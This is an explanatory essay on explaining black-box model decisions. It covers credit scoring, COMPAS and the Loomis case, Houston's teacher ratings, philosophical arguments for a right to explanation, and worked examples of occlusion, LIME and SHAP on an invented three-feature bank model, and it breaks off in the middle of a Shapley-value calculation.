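# Explaining black-box AI decisions: what feature importance shows, what it cannot show, and the duty to use better tools

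## What is a black-box decision, and what would count as explaining it?

A black-box decision is a decision about a person based on the output of a model, where people cannot follow how the model produced that output. Banks use such models when deciding whether to grant loans, and American courts use one to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to give reasons for these models' outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on the subject.

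The field has no agreed definition of "explainable". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares the definitions that official bodies use. US banking regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD wants the people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank that published its formula would meet the US definition, but its customers might not understand the formula.

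### From features to a decision

A model of this kind is a function that takes in features, which are facts about a case such as income or age, and returns a number, the score. Usually a training procedure, not a person, produces the function by fitting it to past cases, such as records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, and the organisation that uses the model chooses the threshold. If a bank raises it, fewer people get loans, even though the model has not changed.

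A simple real example is credit scoring in Germany, where most people who need a credit report get it from a company called SCHUFA. SCHUFA says its current score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. One criterion is the age of a person's oldest bank contract. In SCHUFA's table, a contract less than three months old earns no points, and one at least twenty years old earns the maximum of 69. The bank bases its decision on the total score and the other information it has.

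Now take an invented bank with a far smaller model. It has three features, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): adequate income (I), clean credit record (D) and low-risk district (P). The formula is

score = 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.2·P

and the bank approves any application that scores at least 0.55. Everyone starts from 0.2. A low-risk district adds 0.2. Income and record add 0.4, but only together, because the formula multiplies them and a 0 in either makes the product 0. Assume that each feature is 1 for half of all applicants, independently of the other two.

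| Income and record | Low-risk district | Score | Decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | Yes | 0.8 | Approved | 1/8 |
| Both good | No | 0.6 | Approved | 1/8 |
| At least one not good | Yes | 0.4 | Refused | 3/8 |
| At least one not good | No | 0.2 | Refused | 3/8 |

One applicant has 0 on all three features, scores 0.2, and is refused. The district affects every applicant's score but doesn't change any decision, because a score of 0.6 without it is already enough for approval and a score of 0.4 with it is still too low. So it matters whether an explanation is meant to account for the score or the refusal.

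Anyone can read this formula in a minute, so we can test an explanation by checking it against the formula. The formula is still a black box to the applicant as long as the bank does not disclose it.

### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. The standard example of the first kind is a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Even if its owner published every number, readers would understand little more about how it works. COMPAS, the tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that humans could understand the model, as *Black Boxes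 in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes, citing Rudin.

Disclosing a formula ends its secrecy but doesn't make it less complex. SCHUFA's credit score used to be both secret and complex, at least for consumers. The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. In 2022 the company published an online simulator that showed how the main factors affect a score, but the formula stayed secret, as Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) pointed out. A twelve-criteria score replaced the old one in March 2026, and consumers can now calculate their own result, as Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. To make this possible, SCHUFA had to adopt a formula short enough for consumers to add up, as well as disclose it.

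In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell added another source of opacity, the reader's lack of technical training. Developers can therefore understand a model that is opaque to everyone else, so Afroogh and colleagues define a black box relative to the person examining it. Even the organisation making the decision may not fully understand its model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because they had bought it from someone else. A lender in that position can give a customer little explanation of its decision.

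### Four things people call an explanation

Suppose the refused applicant does ask why. The bank could answer in four quite different ways.

An explanation could name the inputs that mattered. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, thought an adequate explanation must at least show how features relate to predictions, well enough to answer whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. Such explanations usually take the form of feature importance scores, which express how much each feature contributed to one output. Methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients calculate them. The scores don't show what the model does with the inputs. Rudin illustrates this gap with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that count most towards a classification. For one photograph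 of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

The bank could instead show how the model computed its output. For the applicant, I·D is 0 and P is 0, which leaves 0.2. This explanation is complete and easy to check. For a large neural network, the same kind of explanation would list billions of operations, too many for anyone to use.

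A third reply would give the reasons that justified the refusal. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a borrower needs this most, and he thinks the rights to an explanation in European law should be read to include it. He relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judgment has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but not the brain activity that led the judge to the decision, and Górski wants banks to justify their decisions in the same way.

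The German score shows that someone can know how a score is computed without having a justification for it. Soon after the change, the consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One of them, now rated only "good", called the drop neither transparent nor justified. SCHUFA can address the complaint about transparency by pointing to the published points, but these don't explain why a twenty-year-old bank contract should be worth 69 points. In the invented bank, the equivalent question is why the district should count at all. An answer would need evidence that district predicts default and an argument that it is fair to count someone's address against them.

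Górski's analogy has a problem, though. An appeal court can assess a judge's stated reasons on their merits, whatever the judge was actually thinking. But if a bank's model rejected an applicant because of a feature that is a proxy for ethnicity, a well-argued letter about income would hide what the applicant has a right to object to. A justification is useful here only if the facts it cites also moved the score, so it is needed in addition to a correct account of the model and cannot replace one.

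Last, the applicant may want to know whether people with low incomes default more often, and whether low income is the cause. Explanations in this field do not answer these questions about the world, which people often confuse with questions about the model. Rudin writes that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works".

### When a true account of the model misleads

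The best-known example comes from a large medical research project in the mid-1990s, which trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

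The rule accurately described the model and matched the records, in which asthmatics had died less often. Hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care had worked. But the rule was badly wrong about asthma, because asthmatics who do not get to a hospital are at much higher risk than other patients. A hospital that used this model to choose whom to admit would have sent home patients like those who had survived only because they were admitted.

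The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. They reasoned that the neural networks, which predicted better and had trained on the same records, must have learned the same pattern and others that no one had noticed, so they did not use the networks on patients. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a new readable model on records from the same study, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. A better explanation method would not have helped, because the explanation was already correct and the missing information was how the hospitals had treated these patients.

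*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% made the mistake of drawing conclusions about the data instead of the model. One paper used SHAP scores to infer what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. That advice holds only if SHAP describes the model correctly, the model describes the data correctly, and the correlations in the data are causal.

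Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model in which age comes out as important although it has no relation to default. The model uses age only to remove age-related variation from other features that do predict default. A reader who concluded that older (or younger) borrowers are a worse risk would be wrong, even though the model does depend on age.

### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read and apply directly, as the SCHUFA score now is. For other models, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Many of these methods build a simpler stand-in that imitates the black box. Rudin objects that such a stand-in must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original. This is a strong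 argument against imitating a whole model, but a weaker one against a statement about a single case. For example, "With an adequate income and a clean record you would have got the loan" is exactly true, even though it leaves out most of the invented bank's formula.

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produces its outputs, and reproducing those outputs is not enough to show this. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores of a tool that does not use it. ProPublica's model therefore could not establish whether COMPAS uses race.

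A plausible explanation is one that sounds right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "We refused you because of your district." Most people would believe it, and the district did lower the score. But in a low-risk district the same applicant would have scored 0.4 and still been refused.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. The two can seem to conflict, as in Górski's example of a model in which income generally carries half the weight but credit history determines the outcome in one case.

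### What people want explanations for

Some people who ask for an explanation only want to understand what happened to them. Others want recourse, which means changing their circumstances to get a better decision next time, so it matters to them whether they can change a feature. Górski's example is a borrower who cannot become younger but can cancel some credit cards. People contesting a decision need different information because they must show that it was wrong, for example that the default on file belongs to somebody else or that the model counts age where the law forbids it. Auditors and regulators look for faults across all decisions, so they mostly need global explanations. Developers use explanations to find errors like the asthma rule before a model affects anyone.

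An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. The refused applicant can act on being told that approval requires both an adequate income and a clean record. An auditor told only this would not learn about the district, which currently changes no decisions. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.4, the district alone would decide the outcome for three applicants in four.

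## Why do people object to being judged by a model that nobody can explain?

### Three disputes

Eric Loomis saw the risk scores that a model called COMPAS had given him, but not how it had calculated them. Wisconsin prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with the COMPAS scores, which put Loomis at high risk of reoffending on all three scales. The report included a warning that such scores should not be used to decide whether someone goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

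Loomis objected that he could not check the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis could check the 21 answers listed in the report, such as his twelve earlier arrests, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court required future reports to warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. Similarly, a customer of the invented bank could correct a wrong entry for his income but could not find out how much his district counted.

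From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compares the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), revealed that SAS kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers, and that the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had.

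The judge treated whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method and whether the score measured good teaching as two separate questions. Because of the secrecy, teachers could not answer even the first, easier question, so he let them pursue their claim that they had no fair chance to show a mistake. The case was settled. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 towards the legal costs, according to the national teachers' union, AFT.

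In November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained publicly that Goldman Sachs, the issuer of the Apple Card, had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns, and that staff could only point to the algorithm. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The suspicion of discrimination may well have been wrong, but the couple had no way to find that out, and even a regulator with access to the bank's data needed more than a year.

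### Looking after one's own interests

Vredenburgh (2022) offers the most developed argument that people have a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* starts from a test for rights that she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A restriction on what decision makers may do counts as a right only if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes no more burden than everyone could reasonably accept.

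She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning their conduct around them, and getting mistakes corrected. Someone who does not know the rules can do none of these things. The interest matters most in institutions that hold power over people and that they cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices, and she includes private institutions that distribute important goods. Her argument applies to complex models and trade secrets, but also to an ordinary bureaucracy that will not disclose its rules, because all of these threaten the interest.

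Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfair treatment is not an adequate substitute for an explanation. Behm applied for a string of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family to help them. If they were told that they had scored "red", they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it measured that well, so they could not tell that they had grounds for a complaint.

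Vredenburgh asks for explanations that explainable AI does not usually supply. People who want to contest a decision or influence the rules need to know the rule and the main reasons for having it. People who want a better result next time need to know the rule and what generally causes the outcome it rewards, such as which habits help borrowers repay. Those causes are facts about the world, which, as Rudin pointed out, an explanation of a model does not contain. Vredenburgh does not think people generally need the history of the decision made about them. She adds that they should have free expert help, because few have the time or training to use an explanation alone.

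Her best example is the Australian system that sent out automated demands to repay welfare benefits. It estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits in the other six. The system would calculate their income as 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the ones when they earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that a demand was wrong without knowing how the system had processed their file.

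That rule was one line of arithmetic, though. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on researchers to build a simpler stand-in and state its rules. Rudin's objection to stand-ins applies here, and Vredenburgh herself says a false explanation is useless or harmful, because people act on it without success. Her response depends on the stakes. She argues that an institution may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply if the decision imposes serious harm or withholds something they are entitled to. For decisions that give people a benefit, such as a job, she accepts a rougher explanation, provided that competitors are equally well informed.

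### Power that citizens can check

Vredenburgh focuses on the person the model judges. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks decision makers owe explanations mainly to everybody else. His first premise is that models give some people new power over others. If the head of Northpointe tells the engineers to define fairness differently, bail decisions may change in dozens of jurisdictions, and no single official used to have such reach. Lazar then argues that good results alone do not make power acceptable, except in extreme cases. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. Citizens must be able to tell that both conditions hold, and they cannot unless the powerful can explain how they decide.

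The argument depends mostly on that last step, that power which nobody can check is defective even if its holders behave perfectly. Lazar defends it with a story about a town that uses a computer to pick a thousand residents at random as litter constables, tells only them, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. You cannot find out whether she is a constable, so her order gives you no reason to obey, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. He similarly claims that if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, then they are not.

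He wants the whole decision system explained, on request, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. The explanation should cover the rules the system applies, the data it learned from, who made the choices, and on whose authority. It should also show whether changing only a person's race would alter a result, and whether a tiny change in the data would. If publishing the explanation would let people game the system, it can go to elected representatives instead. He thinks private companies owe explanations too, because they exercise power with the community's permission and sometimes govern on its behalf, as when platforms enforce copyright law. But he concedes that the full procedural standards may not apply to a company that is merely selling something.

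The litter constables show what is wrong with secrecy, but it is less clear that they show anything about complexity. A lender could publish its training data, its test results and the names of everyone responsible for a neural network, and still have no idea why the network scores people as it does. For that case, Lazar has a separate argument. He imagines someone who does well by following a horoscope in every decision, and says this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community that governs itself through models it cannot understand is in the same position. This seems right, but it makes opacity one drawback to weigh against others, and Lazar himself treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

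### Public reason and medicine

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure made a stricter demand, that the law should oblige organisations to show they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Da Silva sets out the argument in detail, then rejects it, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The argument draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which says that those who exercise political power must offer reasons that citizens with different moral and religious outlooks could accept. It extends this requirement to decisions about health because they affect vital interests. Doctors and officials cannot always say why they decided as they did, but their institutions compensate with hearings, reviews and appeals. Maclure finds nothing comparable for opaque models.

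Da Silva takes strong requirements for explanation to mean that an organisation would have to say which inputs most probably produced an output, by what sort of mechanism, and why it made sense to rely on them. He replies that medicine already has the institutions Maclure is looking for. A new device has usually gone through clinical trials and a regulator's safety review, and often a decision about public funding, before a doctor uses it. The same institutions let doctors prescribe lithium, although nobody fully understands how it works. Public reason requires a good case for permitting a tool, and test results can provide one.

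Da Silva imagines a diagnostic tool that consistently outperforms the average doctor, on varied patients and on new data, but whose SHAP analysis looks bizarre. He would investigate, but he would leave the tool on the market. I suspect most patients who had benefited from it would agree.

He limits his defence to lower-risk tools, and he admits that some health software escapes review and that regulators often accept weak evidence. His defence also depends on institutions that other fields lack. Nobody ran a clinical trial of EVAAS before Houston used it to decide which teachers to keep, and the district did not audit the scores.

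### Is proven reliability enough?

Da Silva builds on the bioethicist Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) summarise his reasoning in *Machine learning in medicine* before disputing it. London argues that doctors make decisions using a mixture of anecdote, trial evidence, association and causal knowledge, so people who insist on explicable models overestimate how explicable medicine is. He thinks researchers should focus on showing that a model works, repeatedly and in new settings. In his view, a patient choosing between a treatment that doctors understand and one that works better for unknown reasons would sensibly take the more effective one.

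In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a theory to support this position. They argue that a doctor may believe a model's output if the process behind it is reliable, and that testing, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures can establish that reliability without anyone looking inside the model. But they add that being justified in believing an output is not enough to justify acting on it, because the action raises separate moral questions.

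Yoon and colleagues object that a test can miss a fault that an explanation would expose. They cite a classifier that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background, which worked as long as the wolves stood in snow. The pneumonia models are a more serious case. A neural network rated asthmatics low-risk, yet it would have passed any test on the hospital records. A trial that used the network to decide whom to admit could have revealed the error, but only by sending asthmatics home. Reliability in tests is therefore a good answer to the objection about opacity only if the test conditions resemble those in which the model will be used.

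In many fields no such test exists. Lazar accepts that patients may rely on an unexplained treatment, because researchers can run controlled trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. Lenders and police forces often meet none of these conditions. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

In 2020 Maya Krishnan argued instead that interpretability is only a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and that there are often better ways to reach them. The Apple Card inquiry fits her view, since the regulator looked for discrimination in the bank's decisions and the couple's demand for an explanation played no part in the answer. Both sides cite a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a commercial algorithm, applied to millions of Americans, was biased against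 Black patients. Da Silva stresses that the researchers found the bias without an explainable model. Yoon and colleagues reply that this took unusually detailed data and a good deal of ingenuity, and would have been easier if the researchers could have seen the algorithm's reasoning. Both are right, which suggests that explanation makes bias easier to find but is not necessary for finding it.

Vredenburgh could accept Krishnan's premise, because she too values explanations for what people can do with them. She claims only that nothing else serves that purpose as well. A more recent paper, *No right to an explanation*, disputes this. It distinguishes several things a "right to an explanation" might mean, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, and argues that in most cases people have no such right.

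### Is a justification enough?

Górski wanted banks to justify their decisions the way judges do. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further and argue that a justification can replace an explanation altogether. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal court looks only for normative reasons, and does not ask whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is sympathetic to the police.

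Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Knowing which inputs lowered his rank would not show him whether the ranking was right. He needs a moral argument about how to weigh need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life, and an assurance that race plays no part. The authors believe no automated method can make that argument, so people have to. The argument must also be checked against the results. If fifty older white patients in poor health all rank above fifty young Black patients in good health, the hospital will struggle to defend the queue, however the algorithm works.

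But two of their own examples count against them. In a footnote they accept that a bribe to the trial judge would matter on appeal, and a bribe is a motivating reason. They also describe an organ-allocation program that is fully transparent, and fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They argue that understanding this program would destroy people's trust in it, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. But people would be right to stop trusting it, and they would do so because they could read the program. An audit of the results would have caught the fault only if someone had thought to compare patients by the car they drove.

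Lazar objects that a justification shows at most that a decision was good, not how the decision maker reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. People most need an explanation when the decision was bad, but then there is no justification to give.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had any effect when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the real causes of their choices and instead name causes that seem plausible. In the terms used in explainable AI, their explanations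 are plausible but may not be faithful to what caused the choice.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. If a loan officer may unknowingly make up the reasons she gives for a decision, it is odd to forbid a model because nobody can trace how it reaches one. Babic and colleagues agree that the human mind "is much like a black box".

The usual reply is that we can question people and hold them responsible. An appeal panel can give the loan officer a new fact and see whether she changes her mind, and her employer can discipline her if she ignored the rules. None of this requires her to understand her own brain. Lazar argues that institutions in general can report what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without analysing anyone's private motives. Vredenburgh notes that US discrimination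 law is already based on the assumption that motives are hard to see. Under that law, an employer whose decisions show a suspicious pattern must justify its practice.

People can also question the organisation behind a model, which weakens this reply. Houston's school district could not explain the scores to its teachers because the company that sold them would not explain them, but the district could have insisted on a different contract. Models are also easier to examine than people in one respect, because an auditor with access can run the same application a thousand times and change one feature each time, whereas a loan officer would notice the repeated applications.

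Opaque models still differ from human judges in two ways. First, a prejudiced loan officer affects only her own customers, but a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores, in the same way. Second, opacity changes who is to blame for a bad decision. Yoon and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows a well-tested model and sends home a patient with COVID-19 who needed a ventilator. Much of the blame is hers if she could see that the model's reasoning was faulty, but if she could not, more of it falls on developers and testers whom the patient has never met.

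### Where the two sides part

Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with a neural network. Tests show that the network predicts default very well and treats different groups fairly, and the bank publishes the results and defends its lending policy in public. Nobody can explain how the network arrives at a score. London would say the bank has done what it should, and so would Babic and colleagues. Vredenburgh would object that applicants still cannot plan around a rule that nobody can state. Lazar would criticise the bank much less than COMPAS, but would still count the community's lack of understanding as a loss. Better tests would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether people are wronged when they cannot check or use a rule, even if the rule works well.

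Other parts of the dispute depend on facts. Reliability can replace explanation only where someone can measure it, which is more often possible for a diagnostic tool than for a teacher's rating. The two sides also make opposite assumptions about explanation methods. Vredenburgh expects computer scientists to supply accurate summaries of complex models at low cost, while Babic and colleagues think that trying to recover a model's real reasons with LIME or SHAP is "doomed to fail". If they are right, Vredenburgh's argument still holds but becomes more demanding. Where a decision can do serious harm, an institution that cannot state its model's rule accurately would have to stop using the model.

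## How do feature-importance methods arrive at their scores?

Feature-importance methods run a model on altered versions of a case, or calculate how its output would respond to alterations, and turn the results into one number per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods all simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain (such as a single prediction or accuracy over a whole dataset), and how they summarise the results. The idea behind them is what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, which tests whether something matters by comparing two cases that are alike in everything else.

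Banks and insurers already rely on such methods. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some explainability method. The most popular were general rankings of features (72%) and SHAP (64%), and over half of the firms used three or more methods. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) names SHAP and LIME as the two most popular methods across fields, based on the literature and on how many programmers have bookmarked the software.

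The invented bank is small enough to work through each method by hand. Its model is

f = 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.2·P

where I is adequate income, D a clean credit record and P a low-risk district. The applicant has 0 on all three and scores 0.2, and the bank approves from 0.55. Below, f stands for the model, x for the case it is scoring, and xᵢ for the value of feature i in that case.

### Changing one feature at a time

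The simplest method changes one feature, leaves the rest alone, and records the difference in the output:

change(i) = f(x with feature i changed) − f(x)

If only the applicant's income changed, to adequate, the score would be 0.2 + 0.4·1·0 + 0.2·0 = 0.2, a change of 0. A clean record alone also does not change the score. A low-risk district alone raises it to 0.4, a change of 0.2.

The two zeros are correct, but they leave out most of the formula. Income and record matter only in combination, and a method that never changes two features together cannot detect this. Such a method also fails when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a bank accepts anyone who has either a good income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, removing either one changes nothing, so both would score zero even though together they are the whole reason for the approval.

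A single pixel rarely affects how a model classifies a photograph, so the image version of this method removes a patch at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their neural network recognised objects or just their surroundings. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability the network gave the correct label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left the dog's ball visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Researchers now call this technique occlusion.

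The method takes little compute, since it needs one run of the model for each feature or patch, plus one for the original. It also shares a difficulty with every later method. A model cannot run with part of its input missing, so "removing" something always means replacing it, here with grey, and a different replacement may produce a different score.

### LIME: a simple formula for nearby cases

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME changes many features at once, thousands of times, and summarises the outcomes in a linear formula, in which each feature adds a fixed amount. This relies on a complicated model being almost linear near a single case, just as a complicated curve looks almost straight up close. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any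 model, including a secret one that an outsider can query.

It proceeds in five steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, each of which can be present (1) or absent (0). In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies by switching off a random selection of parts.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
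5. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, so that it matches the close copies best. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The bracket contains the gap between the model's output and the simple formula's output for the same copy, and this gap is squared. The weight π(z) falls as the distance d between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features in the formula, because people can't take in an explanation with hundreds of terms.

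The invented bank has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. Give all eight the same weight, as a very large σ would. The best coefficient for a feature is then the average score of the four inputs where it is 1, minus the average score of the four where it is 0:

- Income: (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2
- Record: 0.2, by the same sum, because income and record play identical roles
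- District: (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 − (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

The fitted formula is g = 0.1 + 0.2·I + 0.2·D + 0.2·P, so all three features get the same importance score. (If the bank coded the applicant's own values as "present", each score would be −0.2.) This is the best linear formula, but it is still off by 0.1 on all eight inputs. For the applicant, it predicts 0.1 when the true score is 0.2. It also implies that a better income would add 0.2 by itself, when it would add nothing. A smaller σ would give more weight to the inputs closest to the applicant, which would pull the importance scores for income and record towards zero.

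Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggested telling users how well the formula fits. They also pointed out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which switching patches on and off cannot reveal.

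LIME does better at exposing gross errors. One test model in the LIME paper classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with about 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen before. LIME showed that for one post the model relied on words from the message header, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The exact scores hardly mattered here because those words should not have counted at all, whereas someone refused a loan needs a more precise explanation.

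### SHAP: sharing out the gap from the average

Suppose a bank clerk learns an applicant's features one by one and revises the expected score each time. Learning the applicant's income changes the expected score by an amount that depends on what the clerk already knows. If the clerk knows the credit record is bad, the income makes no difference.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to divide a payoff that several players earn together. His rule gives each player the average of what that player adds across every order in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this rule, with features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used the rule to explain individual predictions, as Sarpong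 and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

SHAP first needs a value function, v(S), which gives the expected output when only the features in a set S are known:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

X is a randomly chosen member of the population and E means the average. The formula fixes the features in S at the applicant's values and averages the model's output over the other features. With real data, it is hard to estimate how those other features vary among people who share the applicant's values for S. Lundberg and Lee therefore allow the shortcut of treating the features as independent and filling in the features outside S with values from the whole population. In the invented bank the features are independent, so the shortcut introduces no error.

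With no features known, v is the average score of all applicants, 0.4. Once the clerk knows that the income is inadequate, I·D must be 0 whatever the record is. The district is still unknown and adds 0.2·0.5 on average, so v = 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3. The other values follow in the same way:

| Features known | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| I | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 |
| P | 0.3 |
| I and D | 0.3 |
| I and P | 0.2 |
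| D and P | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.2 |

The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3·2·1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. The second bracket is what i adds when the features in S are already known.

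For income, the sets S are the empty set, {D}, {P} and {D, P}:

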